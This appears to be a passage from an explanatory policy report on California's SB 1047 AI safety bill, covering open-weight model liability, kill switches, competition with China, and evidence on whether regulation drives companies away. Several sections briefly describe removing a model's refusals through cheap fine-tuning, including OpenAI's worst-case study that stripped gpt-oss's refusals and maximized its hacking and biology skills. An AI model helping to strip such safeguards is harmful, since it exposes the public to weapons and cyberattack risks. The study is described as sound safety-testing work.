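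Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can exploit a back door in encryption. That would be a serious flaw in a switch built into the model, but the committee had explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model. For a hosted model, being able to turn off the servers could be enough.

The kill-switch objection was out of date once lawmakers added the missing limit in August. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, still said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies could not ensure that an "off switch" was effective. The venture capital association NVCA also objected to a kill switch in an August letter, quoting language about "hazardous capability" that lawmakers had removed in June.

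### What the final text still required

Lemley's claim that compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers was better supported. In the bill's enrolled text, several duties covered derivatives even if the developer did not control them. Developers would have had to test the risks of modified copies and take reasonable care to keep them from causing critical harm. They would also have had to take reasonable care to make the actions of those copies traceable, which is difficult when users can remove any identifying mark.

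Some duties might never have ended. For example, developers would have had to file a statement of compliance every year for as long as the model remained in public use. The owner of a hosted model could have retired it and stopped filing, but a company that had published its weights could not have made people stop using them. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Chamber of Progress, complained that open developers would take on "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining. He overstated the duty in the final text, which required only reasonable care, but he was right that the responsibility had no clear end.

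For open-weight models, the bill's most important provision was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose Meta had tested a new Llama model and found that it could break into a power grid's control systems once its refusals were removed. A court might have accepted strong refusals, monitoring and account bans as reasonable safeguards if Meta hosted the model itself. But if Meta published the weights knowing that someone could remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars, the court could easily have found the release unreasonable.

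Meta could have cited the bill's apparent drafting error on cheap fine-tuning to argue that a copy modified for $200 was not covered, but relying on that argument would have been unwise.

Understanding AI asked whether a developer could have defended a release by citing its benefits, for example if a model prevented more cyberattacks than it enabled. The bill did not address this, but a developer probably could have. "Unreasonable risk" is a term from negligence law, and the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, which courts often follow, defines a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. A developer could therefore have argued that the model helped defenders more than attackers. It would have needed good evidence, and the argument would have been harder to make for biological weapons, because a cure or vaccine may take much longer to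 develop than the weapon.

### Would the threat of a lawsuit have been enough?

Supporters thought the developer of a dangerous open model should have to answer this question. Understanding AI quoted Zvi Mowshowitz as saying, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could not take the model back after releasing it. Bengio wanted a democratic process, not the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

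Opponents answered that the law would also stop releases that a court would have allowed. Understanding AI argued that cautious corporate lawyers would plan for the worst plausible interpretation and advise Meta not to publish any model above the thresholds. The best models might then have all been proprietary, and the open ones much weaker. In an August 7 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that, for the time being, the government should monitor open models for risks instead of restricting them. An agency of the US Commerce Department had recommended the same approach a week earlier.

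The opponents' argument is strong because a company that gives away its model's weights earns nothing from most copies, so even a small chance of a large court judgment might outweigh its indirect gains. A company that sells access to its model can raise prices to cover its legal risk.

Lawmakers reduced this risk in August by excluding harms that a developer's model had not materially enabled, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener thought the changes reflected concerns from the open-source community. Mozilla still opposed the bill after it passed. A company with clean test results would have had little reason to fear the final text, but one with ambiguous results might well have kept its weights private. Whether that would have been good or bad depends on how dangerous the model was.

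### Can safeguards survive a release?

Mozilla wrote in its August letter that responsibly certifying outcomes for open models was "difficult if not impossible", particularly for modified copies. A year later, OpenAI tried to measure the most harm that modified copies of its own model could do.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had delayed the release for further safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) then simulated what a well-funded attacker might do with the larger model. They trained it to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and at tasks related to biological threats, for which it used a web browser.

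The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

The study weakens the argument that open developers could not have complied. A developer can remove the safeguards itself, make the model as dangerous as it can, and compare the result with what is already available. But gpt-oss was an easy case because it was weaker than OpenAI's best models. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and had added protections that included monitoring its use, which it could not have done with downloaded copies.

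SB 1047 would not have applied to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's documentation. At $3 an hour, that comes to about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so its safety depends less on refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which had signed Mozilla's letter, took part in the work. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

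This is much better than a safeguard that an attacker can remove with a few hundred examples, but it would not stop a determined expert. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one rented chip can do in less than a day. Collecting that much specialist text is harder than getting the computing power. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker could connect one to a search engine to provide it.

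Filtering training data would probably work less well against hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill that no developer wants to remove. Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer that had filtered its data would still have had to explain why the model's remaining skills were safe to release.

Both filtering and a test like OpenAI's would have counted in a developer's favor in court. A developer that had done neither would have had a much weaker defense in 2026 than in 2024, when there was little such work to compare its conduct with.

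### If American companies hold back, will Chinese models take over?

Many opponents argued that holding back American open models would only help China. Companies and researchers build on the best open model they can get, so if American developers stopped releasing them, their users would switch to Chinese models. Dangerous capabilities would still be available to anyone, while the United States would lose customers and influence over technical standards. Andreessen Horowitz called it "the worst time" to burden American developers, because Chinese companies were catching up quickly.

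Ion Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese models took the lead within that time anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, and both outperformed Meta's best open model on many tests. Developers in many countries have also built models on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

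SB 1047 never took effect, so it cannot have caused this gap. It might have widened the gap if it had become law, but its thresholds would have left American companies plenty of room to compete. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, less than 6% of the bill's $100 million threshold. An American company could have released a model as expensive as V3 without being subject to any of the bill's safety duties.

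Companies also have their own reasons not to release model weights. In July 2025, with no such duty in force, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as its models approached superintelligence.

The objection is stronger for larger models. California would have struggled to penalize a laboratory in Beijing, so the bill would in practice have restrained American developers more than Chinese ones. If a Chinese company was going to publish an equally capable model within months, stopping an American release would only have briefly delayed public access to such a model.

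Under the bill's causation rule, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's model, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. If an equally capable Chinese model was already available to download, an American developer could have argued that its own release had made no difference. The attorney general might have replied that the bill's exclusion for public information did not count other covered models as sources. Still, the legal risk would have been greatest for an open model much more capable than all the others, which would also have given attackers the most new help.

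American open models can help Chinese developers too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used an older Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Publishing the strongest American weights would therefore help American companies compete for users while giving their Chinese rivals models to build on.

Even a delay of a few months can be useful. If a model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids, its developer can first give access to the companies that maintain that software, so they can repair at least some of the flaws before anyone can download the model.

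## Why did opponents expect AI companies to leave California?

Opponents expected SB 1047 to cause innovation flight, the movement of companies, staff or investment away from a place because of its rules. Chamber of Progress warned that tech companies would "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. Other opponents expected founders to start companies elsewhere, developers to train models in other states or stop serving Californians, and China to benefit. Opponents often treated these predictions as one, but each depends on different facts.

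### What "leaving" could mean

Andreessen Horowitz named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters to other states or built major facilities there. All three had announced their plans by 2021, well before the bill. According to a headline in the firm's footnotes, HP's sister company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, moved to Houston to save costs and recruit talent. Moving its headquarters would not have helped a developer avoid the bill's duties, because they did not depend on where the headquarters were.

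Incorporating elsewhere is even easier, since it requires only paperwork. OpenAI quoted Representative Lofgren's warning of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions". Google's parent company and Meta were already incorporated in Delaware in 2024, though their offices were in California. The bill's duties did not depend on where a company was incorporated either.

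OpenAI also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Zvi complained in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that the company gave no mechanism or evidence and did not name one harmful provision. Andreessen Horowitz did offer a mechanism, arguing that most technology rules start to apply when a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated developers even if they never sold anything. A research-only laboratory could therefore have faced duties in California that it would not have had in another state.

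Y Combinator was more concerned about new companies. In its June letter, quoted in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, it argued that companies outside California would escape the bill, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". That would be true only if founders expected to train a covered model one day and the bill applied only to companies in California.

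Andreessen Horowitz also thought developers would build their models outside California to avoid the July text's shutdown requirement. This would have been the easiest kind of move, because engineers can run a training job in a data center hundreds of miles away.

Lofgren also warned that a developer could stay in California but refuse to serve Californians. Andreessen Horowitz said that Meta and Apple had recently held back AI products from the European Union. Meta did say it would not release its newest Llama model there. Apple is a weaker example, because the article the firm cited says only that Apple might delay some features, and attributes this to a law on competition among large technology companies. Still, companies do withhold products over regulation. Withholding a model from one American state would be harder, and impossible for a company that publishes its weights for anyone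 to download.

The warnings about China do not fit well with the warnings that companies would leave California. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin takes jobs and tax revenue from California but remains American. If developers could easily have avoided the bill by moving to Texas, it could not have held American AI back very much. Opponents could make both arguments only by claiming that moving was easy enough to tempt companies but disruptive enough to slow them down. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by arguing that federal rules would help the country stay ahead of China, which is a point about who should regulate rather than where companies would go.

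### Would moving have put a company out of the bill's reach?

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener told the two investment firms that moving out of California would not exempt developers from the bill. It applied to any developer "doing business in California", he wrote, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". He gave OpenAI the same answer in August, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

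Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill did not limit its coverage to developers that did business in California, dealt with Californians or had some other connection to the state. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving.

The firm was right about the wording, which the August amendments did not change. The enrolled bill defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", and neither that definition nor the one of "person" mentions California. The drafters could have copied the state's main privacy law, which limits its definition of a business to companies that do business in the state.

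The bill does contain one geographic limit. It defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state", so an attack that blacked out only Chicago might not have counted as a critical harm under the clause on cyberattacks. The clauses on weapons and on models acting with limited human oversight have no such limit. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign website, described enforcement after "severe harm to Californian citizens", but the bill's text does not restrict enforcement to harm to Californians.

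But the firm's conclusion does not follow for a company that kept its California customers. The bill attached duties to particular acts, including training a model, using it and making it available. A company in Austin that sells access to people in Los Angeles is making its model available in California. A court could have applied the release duties to those sales without regulating anything that happened in Texas. The duties that came before training would have been harder to apply, because the company would have planned and trained the model entirely in another state.

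| What the developer does | Duties before training | Duties before use or release |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its head office but still trains and sells in California | Apply | Apply |
| Trains in Texas and sells to Californians | Doubtful | Probably apply |
| Trains in California and refuses Californian customers | Apply | Apply if its Californian staff use the model in their work; otherwise doubtful |
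| Trains, uses and sells the model only outside California | Probably do not apply | Probably do not apply |

Wiener's reading of the bill was therefore better for most large developers, since few would give up their Californian customers. He also accepted that a laboratory could avoid the bill if it stopped doing business in the state, so the two sides really disagreed only about companies that trained models elsewhere and sold them in California. Many cases would not have fit the table neatly, because the bill has no rule for a model whose engineers work in San Francisco while its chips are in Texas.

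Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill placed "tremendous" burdens on business between states, which might make it unconstitutional, and also that it did not regulate developers outside California. The second argument weakened the first, because the less the bill applied outside the state, the less it could have burdened companies there.

### What would a developer have saved by leaving?

Suppose a developer uses $1 billion of computing power to train a model and earns $20 billion a year from American customers. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the training cost, or $100 million. California has about 14% of the US economy. If the developer earns the same share of its American revenue there, leaving the state would cost it about $2.8 billion a year.

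The developer would lose less than the full revenue, because it would no longer pay to serve those customers. At a profit margin of 10%, it would lose $280 million a year, which is still nearly three times the penalty. The penalty was also only a possibility, and if the developer had a 5% chance of incurring it in a given year, the expected cost for that year would be $5 million.

A newcomer would have less reason to stay for the sake of its current Californian customers. A company that has raised enough money for a $500 million training run but has only $100 million in American revenue could face a first penalty of $50 million, while its Californian sales would bring in $14 million a year. Leaving, though, would also mean giving up all the Californian customers it hoped to win later.

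The calculation leaves out several costs that might matter more than the penalty. After a $5 billion disaster, the attorney general could have sought damages that might have exceeded a developer's annual revenue from California. Leaving the state would not have removed that risk entirely, because developers could still have faced ordinary negligence claims.

Delay could have been expensive too. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $1.7 billion a month. If extra testing or a court order delayed a new model and cost the developer a tenth of one month's revenue, the loss would be about $170 million, more than the first penalty. A developer that trained in Texas but kept selling in California might have faced the same delay, since the release duties would probably still have applied.

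Legal uncertainty would have cost a company money whether it stayed or left. If it stayed, it would have paid lawyers to advise on what reasonable care required. If it moved its training out of California, it might have waited years for a court to decide whether the duties that applied before training still applied to it.

In August 2024, unnamed sources said that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of the uncertain regulatory landscape, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*. That is more concrete than anything in OpenAI's letter, but pausing an expansion is much less drastic than leaving the state. On a podcast that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed the threats to relocate as a negotiating tactic, according to the summary in Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and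 SB 1047*. Amodei was not neutral, since he had just told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the bill would have covered his own San Francisco company.

### Why companies might have stayed

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cited an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or move away. The release lists what the industry was worth to California but does not estimate how many companies would leave.

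Its figures also help explain why companies would want to stay. California had 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes listed as most promising. AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of the world total, and the area's companies posted 59% of the country's AI job openings. A company that left would have been farther from the investors and engineers it needed, and from many of its suppliers, such as cloud providers and chip designers.

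The Chamber also reported that one AI-related sector had 3,496 workplaces in California and generated about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax. Losing 5% of that tax base would have cost the state about $93 million a year. But very few of those workplaces could have belonged to a company able to spend $100 million training one model, so the bill's safety duties would not have given most of them a direct reason to leave.

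California law makes it harder for companies to keep their staff. The state does not enforce most non-compete clauses, which are contract terms that stop employees from joining or starting a rival. An engineer can therefore leave one AI laboratory and join another within days, which helps startups recruit and lets employees become founders. An established company might prefer a state that enforces these clauses, but it would have to persuade its engineers to move somewhere with fewer employers and less freedom to change jobs.

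Wiener relied on this concentration of talent and money in his letter, writing that at the forefront of technology, "Miami and Austin are not a thing". He added that people had declared San Francisco's tech scene finished before, and it "came roaring back". Andreessen Horowitz responded with figures on new businesses and tech jobs that made California's position look less secure. A region can remain dominant and still lose some companies it would otherwise have had.

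### The companies that never start

The opponents' prediction could come true even if no large laboratory left California. A founder might choose Austin over San Francisco, or an established company might put its next research team in another state, and nobody would record either as a departure. Gregor Hofer, who runs Rapport and Speech Graphics, said in ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* that strict rules could deter both startups and established businesses from doing cutting-edge research in California. Over ten years, losses like these could hurt the state more than one well-publicized move.

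Founders might also have reacted to the bill's reputation without checking whether it applied to them. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", but founders were more likely to read Y Combinator's letter, which warned about jail. If some had gone elsewhere because of that warning, the opponents' campaign would have been partly to blame.

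The argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because neither side can identify companies that were never founded. It is less convincing for the companies the bill would have covered, because a founder who needs $100 million for one training run has a strong reason to be near investors who can provide it. A founder who needs much less would have had to worry only about indirect effects or the legislature lowering the thresholds later.

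### Did opponents repeat the claim against later bills?

Brian Rice, a policy executive at Meta, gave a vaguer version of this warning in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53 and Meta was launching its committee for California state races. He said the state's approach to regulation could put California's technology leadership at risk, but he did not predict that Meta or anyone else would leave.

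Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it favored SB 53's disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. SB 53 required much less of developers, so a milder reaction to it does not prove that the 2024 threats were a bluff.

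## What does the evidence say about regulation driving companies and investment away?

No American state has yet enforced a duty of care like SB 1047's against frontier AI developers, so economists have not been able to measure whether one would drive developers away. The closest evidence comes from studies of European privacy law, American product liability, French labor law and medical malpractice in Texas. In these studies, costly or uncertain rules often changed which projects companies took on and which startups investors funded. There is much less evidence that established businesses or professionals moved to escape the rules.

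### Venture investment after the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on May 25, 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. They used difference-in-differences, which measures the change in a group affected by a new law and subtracts the change in a similar, unaffected group. EU and US investment had followed similar trends until GDPR took effect. Afterwards, EU ventures closed 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less per deal on average, relative to American ventures.

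That study had only four months of data from after the law took effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the published version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1% relative fall in monthly deals. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied heavily on data. The fall was largest in the first six months, but part of it lasted through the next six.

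These are relative figures. If investors moved $10 million from Europe to America, the money would count in the comparison as both a European loss and an American gain. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that this might have inflated their estimates. But the published version found a similar gap when it compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, which suggests that most of the gap was a real European decline.

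*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that the European industries most exposed to the law had a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds with American investors and no European ones. Americans also led fewer rounds, so European startups lost some American help in organizing finance as well as American money.

This is good evidence that regulation can quickly deter investment in young companies, but the GDPR applied to far more of them than SB 1047 would have. A three-person startup with European users had to comply with the GDPR. The median European deal in the 2018 study was $1.42 million, so a startup would have needed about 70 such deals to pay for one training run at SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

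The GDPR's burden also grew with the amount of European data a company handled, so it affected European startups most. SB 1047's duties on releasing models would probably have applied to any developer selling to Californians, wherever it was based, so the burden should have differed less between developers in California and Texas than the GDPR's did between European and American companies.

Uncertainty about the law is the part of the European experience most likely to have recurred in California. INFORMS lists it among the possible causes of the decline, because nobody knew exactly what compliance required and national regulators might enforce the law differently. Only the attorney general would have enforced California's law, but investors would still have had to guess what reasonable care meant.

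### Did the GDPR wipe out a third of Google's apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by almost a million within about a year. The paper concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%.

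The new apps that were never launched matter more than the existing ones that disappeared. A developer that abandons an existing app already knows that few people use it, but nobody can reliably predict which new app will succeed. The law appears to have deterred projects that would have succeeded as well as hopeless ones, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

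Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the paper had mistaken Google's own cleanup of its app store for an effect of the GDPR. Google had begun removing outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules, after ten years without removals on that scale. More than 100,000 apps disappeared from its store in one day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, much as it had before.

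The critique is convincing about the apps that disappeared. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements. That is a share of developers, not apps, and it leaves out anyone who had quit the business, but it fits a smaller effect better than the loss of a third of the store's apps.

The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge didn't affect. One in eleven of the German developers said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. But the GDPR applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had no unaffected apps for comparison. The number of new apps may have been falling anyway, because the stores already had millions.

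A law that covers a few large developers would not deter thousands of hobbyists. But there are so few frontier developers that losing even one future competitor could matter a great deal, and nobody could have predicted which one it would be. The app study supports this worry about companies that never start, but it does not show how likely SB 1047 was to deter one.

### Does liability reduce research?

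Product liability is a closer comparison than privacy law, since it makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In theory it could reduce research by making risky products more expensive to sell, or increase it by rewarding companies that invent safer ones.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared what large American manufacturers spent on liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. Liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs, but reduced innovation at very high levels.

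The 15% figure calls for some caution. Viscusi later wrote in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect were hard to separate. He and Moore had found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales. If new technology attracts lawsuits, companies that do a lot of research will have high liability costs even if liability does nothing to encourage research.

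Later work used changes in the law to get around this problem. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, summarize an earlier study which found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice. They attribute this to doctors having less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries when they had less to fear from lawsuits. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits over a type of device led to fewer new products of that type, but companies did not patent less overall and seem to have developed safer devices.

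These results favor the bill's supporters, who expected liability to push developers into safety research. However, it is unclear whether SB 1047's liability would have been moderate or very high. In most years a careful developer would have paid only the cost of compliance, but after a catastrophe it could have faced unlimited damages. Viscusi also argued that liability falls especially heavily on new products with uncertain risks, a description that fits frontier AI.

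### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

The best evidence for the opponents comes from a case in which suppliers feared lawsuits over other companies' products. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

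Patients then sued DuPont, which had money. Galasso and Luo recount that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $25,000 per claimant. Its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers followed. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. This affected makers of heart valves and pacemakers that had nothing to do with jaw implants.

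Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Buyers' demand for a material is 1 − *p*, where *p* is its price, so nobody will pay more than 1. Each unit sold exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost of *l*. The supplier chooses the price that maximizes its profit,

(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

which is (1 + *l*)/2, and sells (1 − *l*)/2 units. Without liability, it charges 0.5 and sells 0.5. If *l* is 0.4, it charges 0.7 and sells only 0.3. Once *l* reaches 1, no price that buyers would accept covers the risk, and the supplier leaves the market.

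Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had failed. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

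They say the same thing could happen in AI. A frontier developer sells a general-purpose model to thousands of smaller companies, many of which could go bankrupt after an accident, leaving the developer as the obvious company to sue. The developer might decide that customers who design proteins or test the security of power grids bring in too little money to justify the risk, and stop serving them while staying in California.

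SB 1047 would have created less of this danger than the implant lawsuits did, because only the attorney general could have sued under it. DuPont also had far less control over Vitek's implants than a developer has over a model it hosts. The danger would have been greater if courts had held developers liable for any link to a catastrophe, however careful they had been.

Congress responded to the shortage in 1998 by exempting suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. The recovery is an argument for protecting careful suppliers. California could have done that with a safe harbor while keeping the duty of care.

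### French companies that stop short of 50 employees

A rule that applies only to companies above a certain size gives them a reason to stay below it. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet several other requirements. An unusually large number of French companies have just under 50 employees.

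Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just under the limit were also less likely to innovate. When demand grew in their export markets, most companies innovated more, but those near the limit responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules worked like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

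Aghion and colleagues found that the loss was confined to minor improvements, with none among the most original or influential patents. A company gains little from an innovation that takes it just over the limit, from 49 employees to 51, but a breakthrough can take it well past the limit and easily cover the cost of the rules.

SB 1047's $100 million limit could have caused similar behavior. A developer planning to spend $105 million on a training run could have cut it to $99 million and avoided the bill's safety duties with little effect on the model, but one planning to spend $300 million would have had to give up two thirds of its computing power. Leading developers usually increase their training budgets by much more than a few percent at a time, so those tempted to stay under the limit would mostly have been newcomers about to train their first covered model.

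### Did doctors flee Texas?

The closest parallel to the warnings about California comes from Texas. Before the state limited malpractice suits in 2003, campaigners said doctors were fleeing because of lawsuits and high insurance premiums. According to one flier in waiting rooms, 152 counties had no obstetrician. After the change, supporters said doctors were returning in large numbers.

The new law reduced doctors' malpractice liability by limiting compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 per case from doctors and other individual providers, with separate limits for hospitals. Hyman, Silver and colleagues (2012), in *Does Tort Reform Affect Physician Supply?*, calculated that malpractice payouts fell from $24.39 per Texan in 2003 to $5.27 in 2009. The state's largest malpractice insurer said it had halved the cost of coverage.

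They then counted doctors who treated patients, through 2011. They found that the supply was not measurably low before the law and did not measurably improve afterwards. Hyman and colleagues' 2015 version reports the same result for primary care doctors, rural doctors and specialists at high risk of lawsuits. Other factors, such as economic growth and the number of insured patients, probably mattered more.

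The multistate studies that Hyman and colleagues review are consistent with damage caps having small effects on the number of doctors. One found 3.3% more doctors per person three years after states capped damages. Another found no overall change but a gain of 3% to 4% in the most sparsely populated counties, which took six to ten years to appear. A third found gains of 6% to 7% in the five specialties with the highest risk of lawsuits, compared with the five with the lowest risk. In Florida, neurosurgeons did less brain surgery when their premiums rose but stayed in business, as DuPont did when it gave up some of its riskiest work.

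A surgeon who moves from Texas to Oklahoma no longer treats patients under Texas law, but most AI developers would not have escaped SB 1047 by leaving California. If a fall of more than 75% in malpractice payouts did not noticeably change how many doctors worked in Texas, there is reason to doubt confident predictions that a duty of reasonable care would drive AI companies out of San Francisco. The comparison is limited, though, because doctors are tied to their patients and families, while a company can start a new research team almost anywhere.

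### Where the AI money and jobs went

California's share of AI investment did not collapse while lawmakers debated SB 1047. Bay Area startups received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI in both 2023 and 2024, according to the governor's office. Since California's 2025 transparency law took effect in January 2026, investors have put tens of billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco.

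This evidence is weaker than it looks. In Europe, the number of new apps began to fall before the GDPR took effect, so fear of SB 1047 could likewise have reduced investment in the summer of 2024, before the veto. Annual totals could easily hide such a dip because a few very large deals dominate them. OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round three days after the veto, and Databricks announced one of $10 billion that December.

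Investment totals also count money where a company has its headquarters, even if the company spends it elsewhere. OpenAI's best-known data center project is in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk's xAI built its main computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Even without a safety law, developers had good reasons to train models outside California, because they need huge amounts of electricity and land.

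AI jobs are much less concentrated in California than AI investment is. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that California had 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024, ahead of Texas with 8.8% but only slightly more than California's 14% share of the US economy. The 15.7% figure is far below the 59% that the California Chamber of Commerce reported for Bay Area companies alone, so any comparison meant to show whether companies are leaving needs to use the same measure throughout.

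No major AI developer is known to have cited an AI safety law as its reason for moving its headquarters out of California. Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move SpaceX and the social network X to Texas. He called a California law on schools and students' gender identity "the final straw", and also complained about earlier laws. About six weeks later, he endorsed SB 1047.

People also leave California because of taxes and housing costs, and their departures can look like a response to safety law. In late 2025 a health workers' union proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, the day the state's AI transparency law took effect. If an investor left that December, the proposed tax would be a much more likely explanation than a law about publishing safety plans. High rents mainly affect employees and founders without much money,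 and were driving people out of the Bay Area long before SB 1047.

The lack of a visible exodus since January 2026 cannot settle the argument about a duty of care. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so it does not create the uncertainty that opponents of SB 1047 feared. The AI boom also makes small losses hard to see. If a stricter law had cut California's AI growth from 40% a year to 35%, the state would still have seemed to thrive.

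### Products that Apple and Meta withheld from Europe

Opponents had better examples of companies withholding products than of companies moving. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. American iPhone users got the first features in October 2024, and European users got them at the end of March 2025.

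The Digital Markets Act's obligations applied to Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to its Mac operating system. Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024, five months before iPhone users in the same countries. A lack of translations therefore cannot explain the whole delay on iPhones, and the law seems to have been a cause. In 2025, Apple also released live translation through its AirPods earphones about three months late in the EU.

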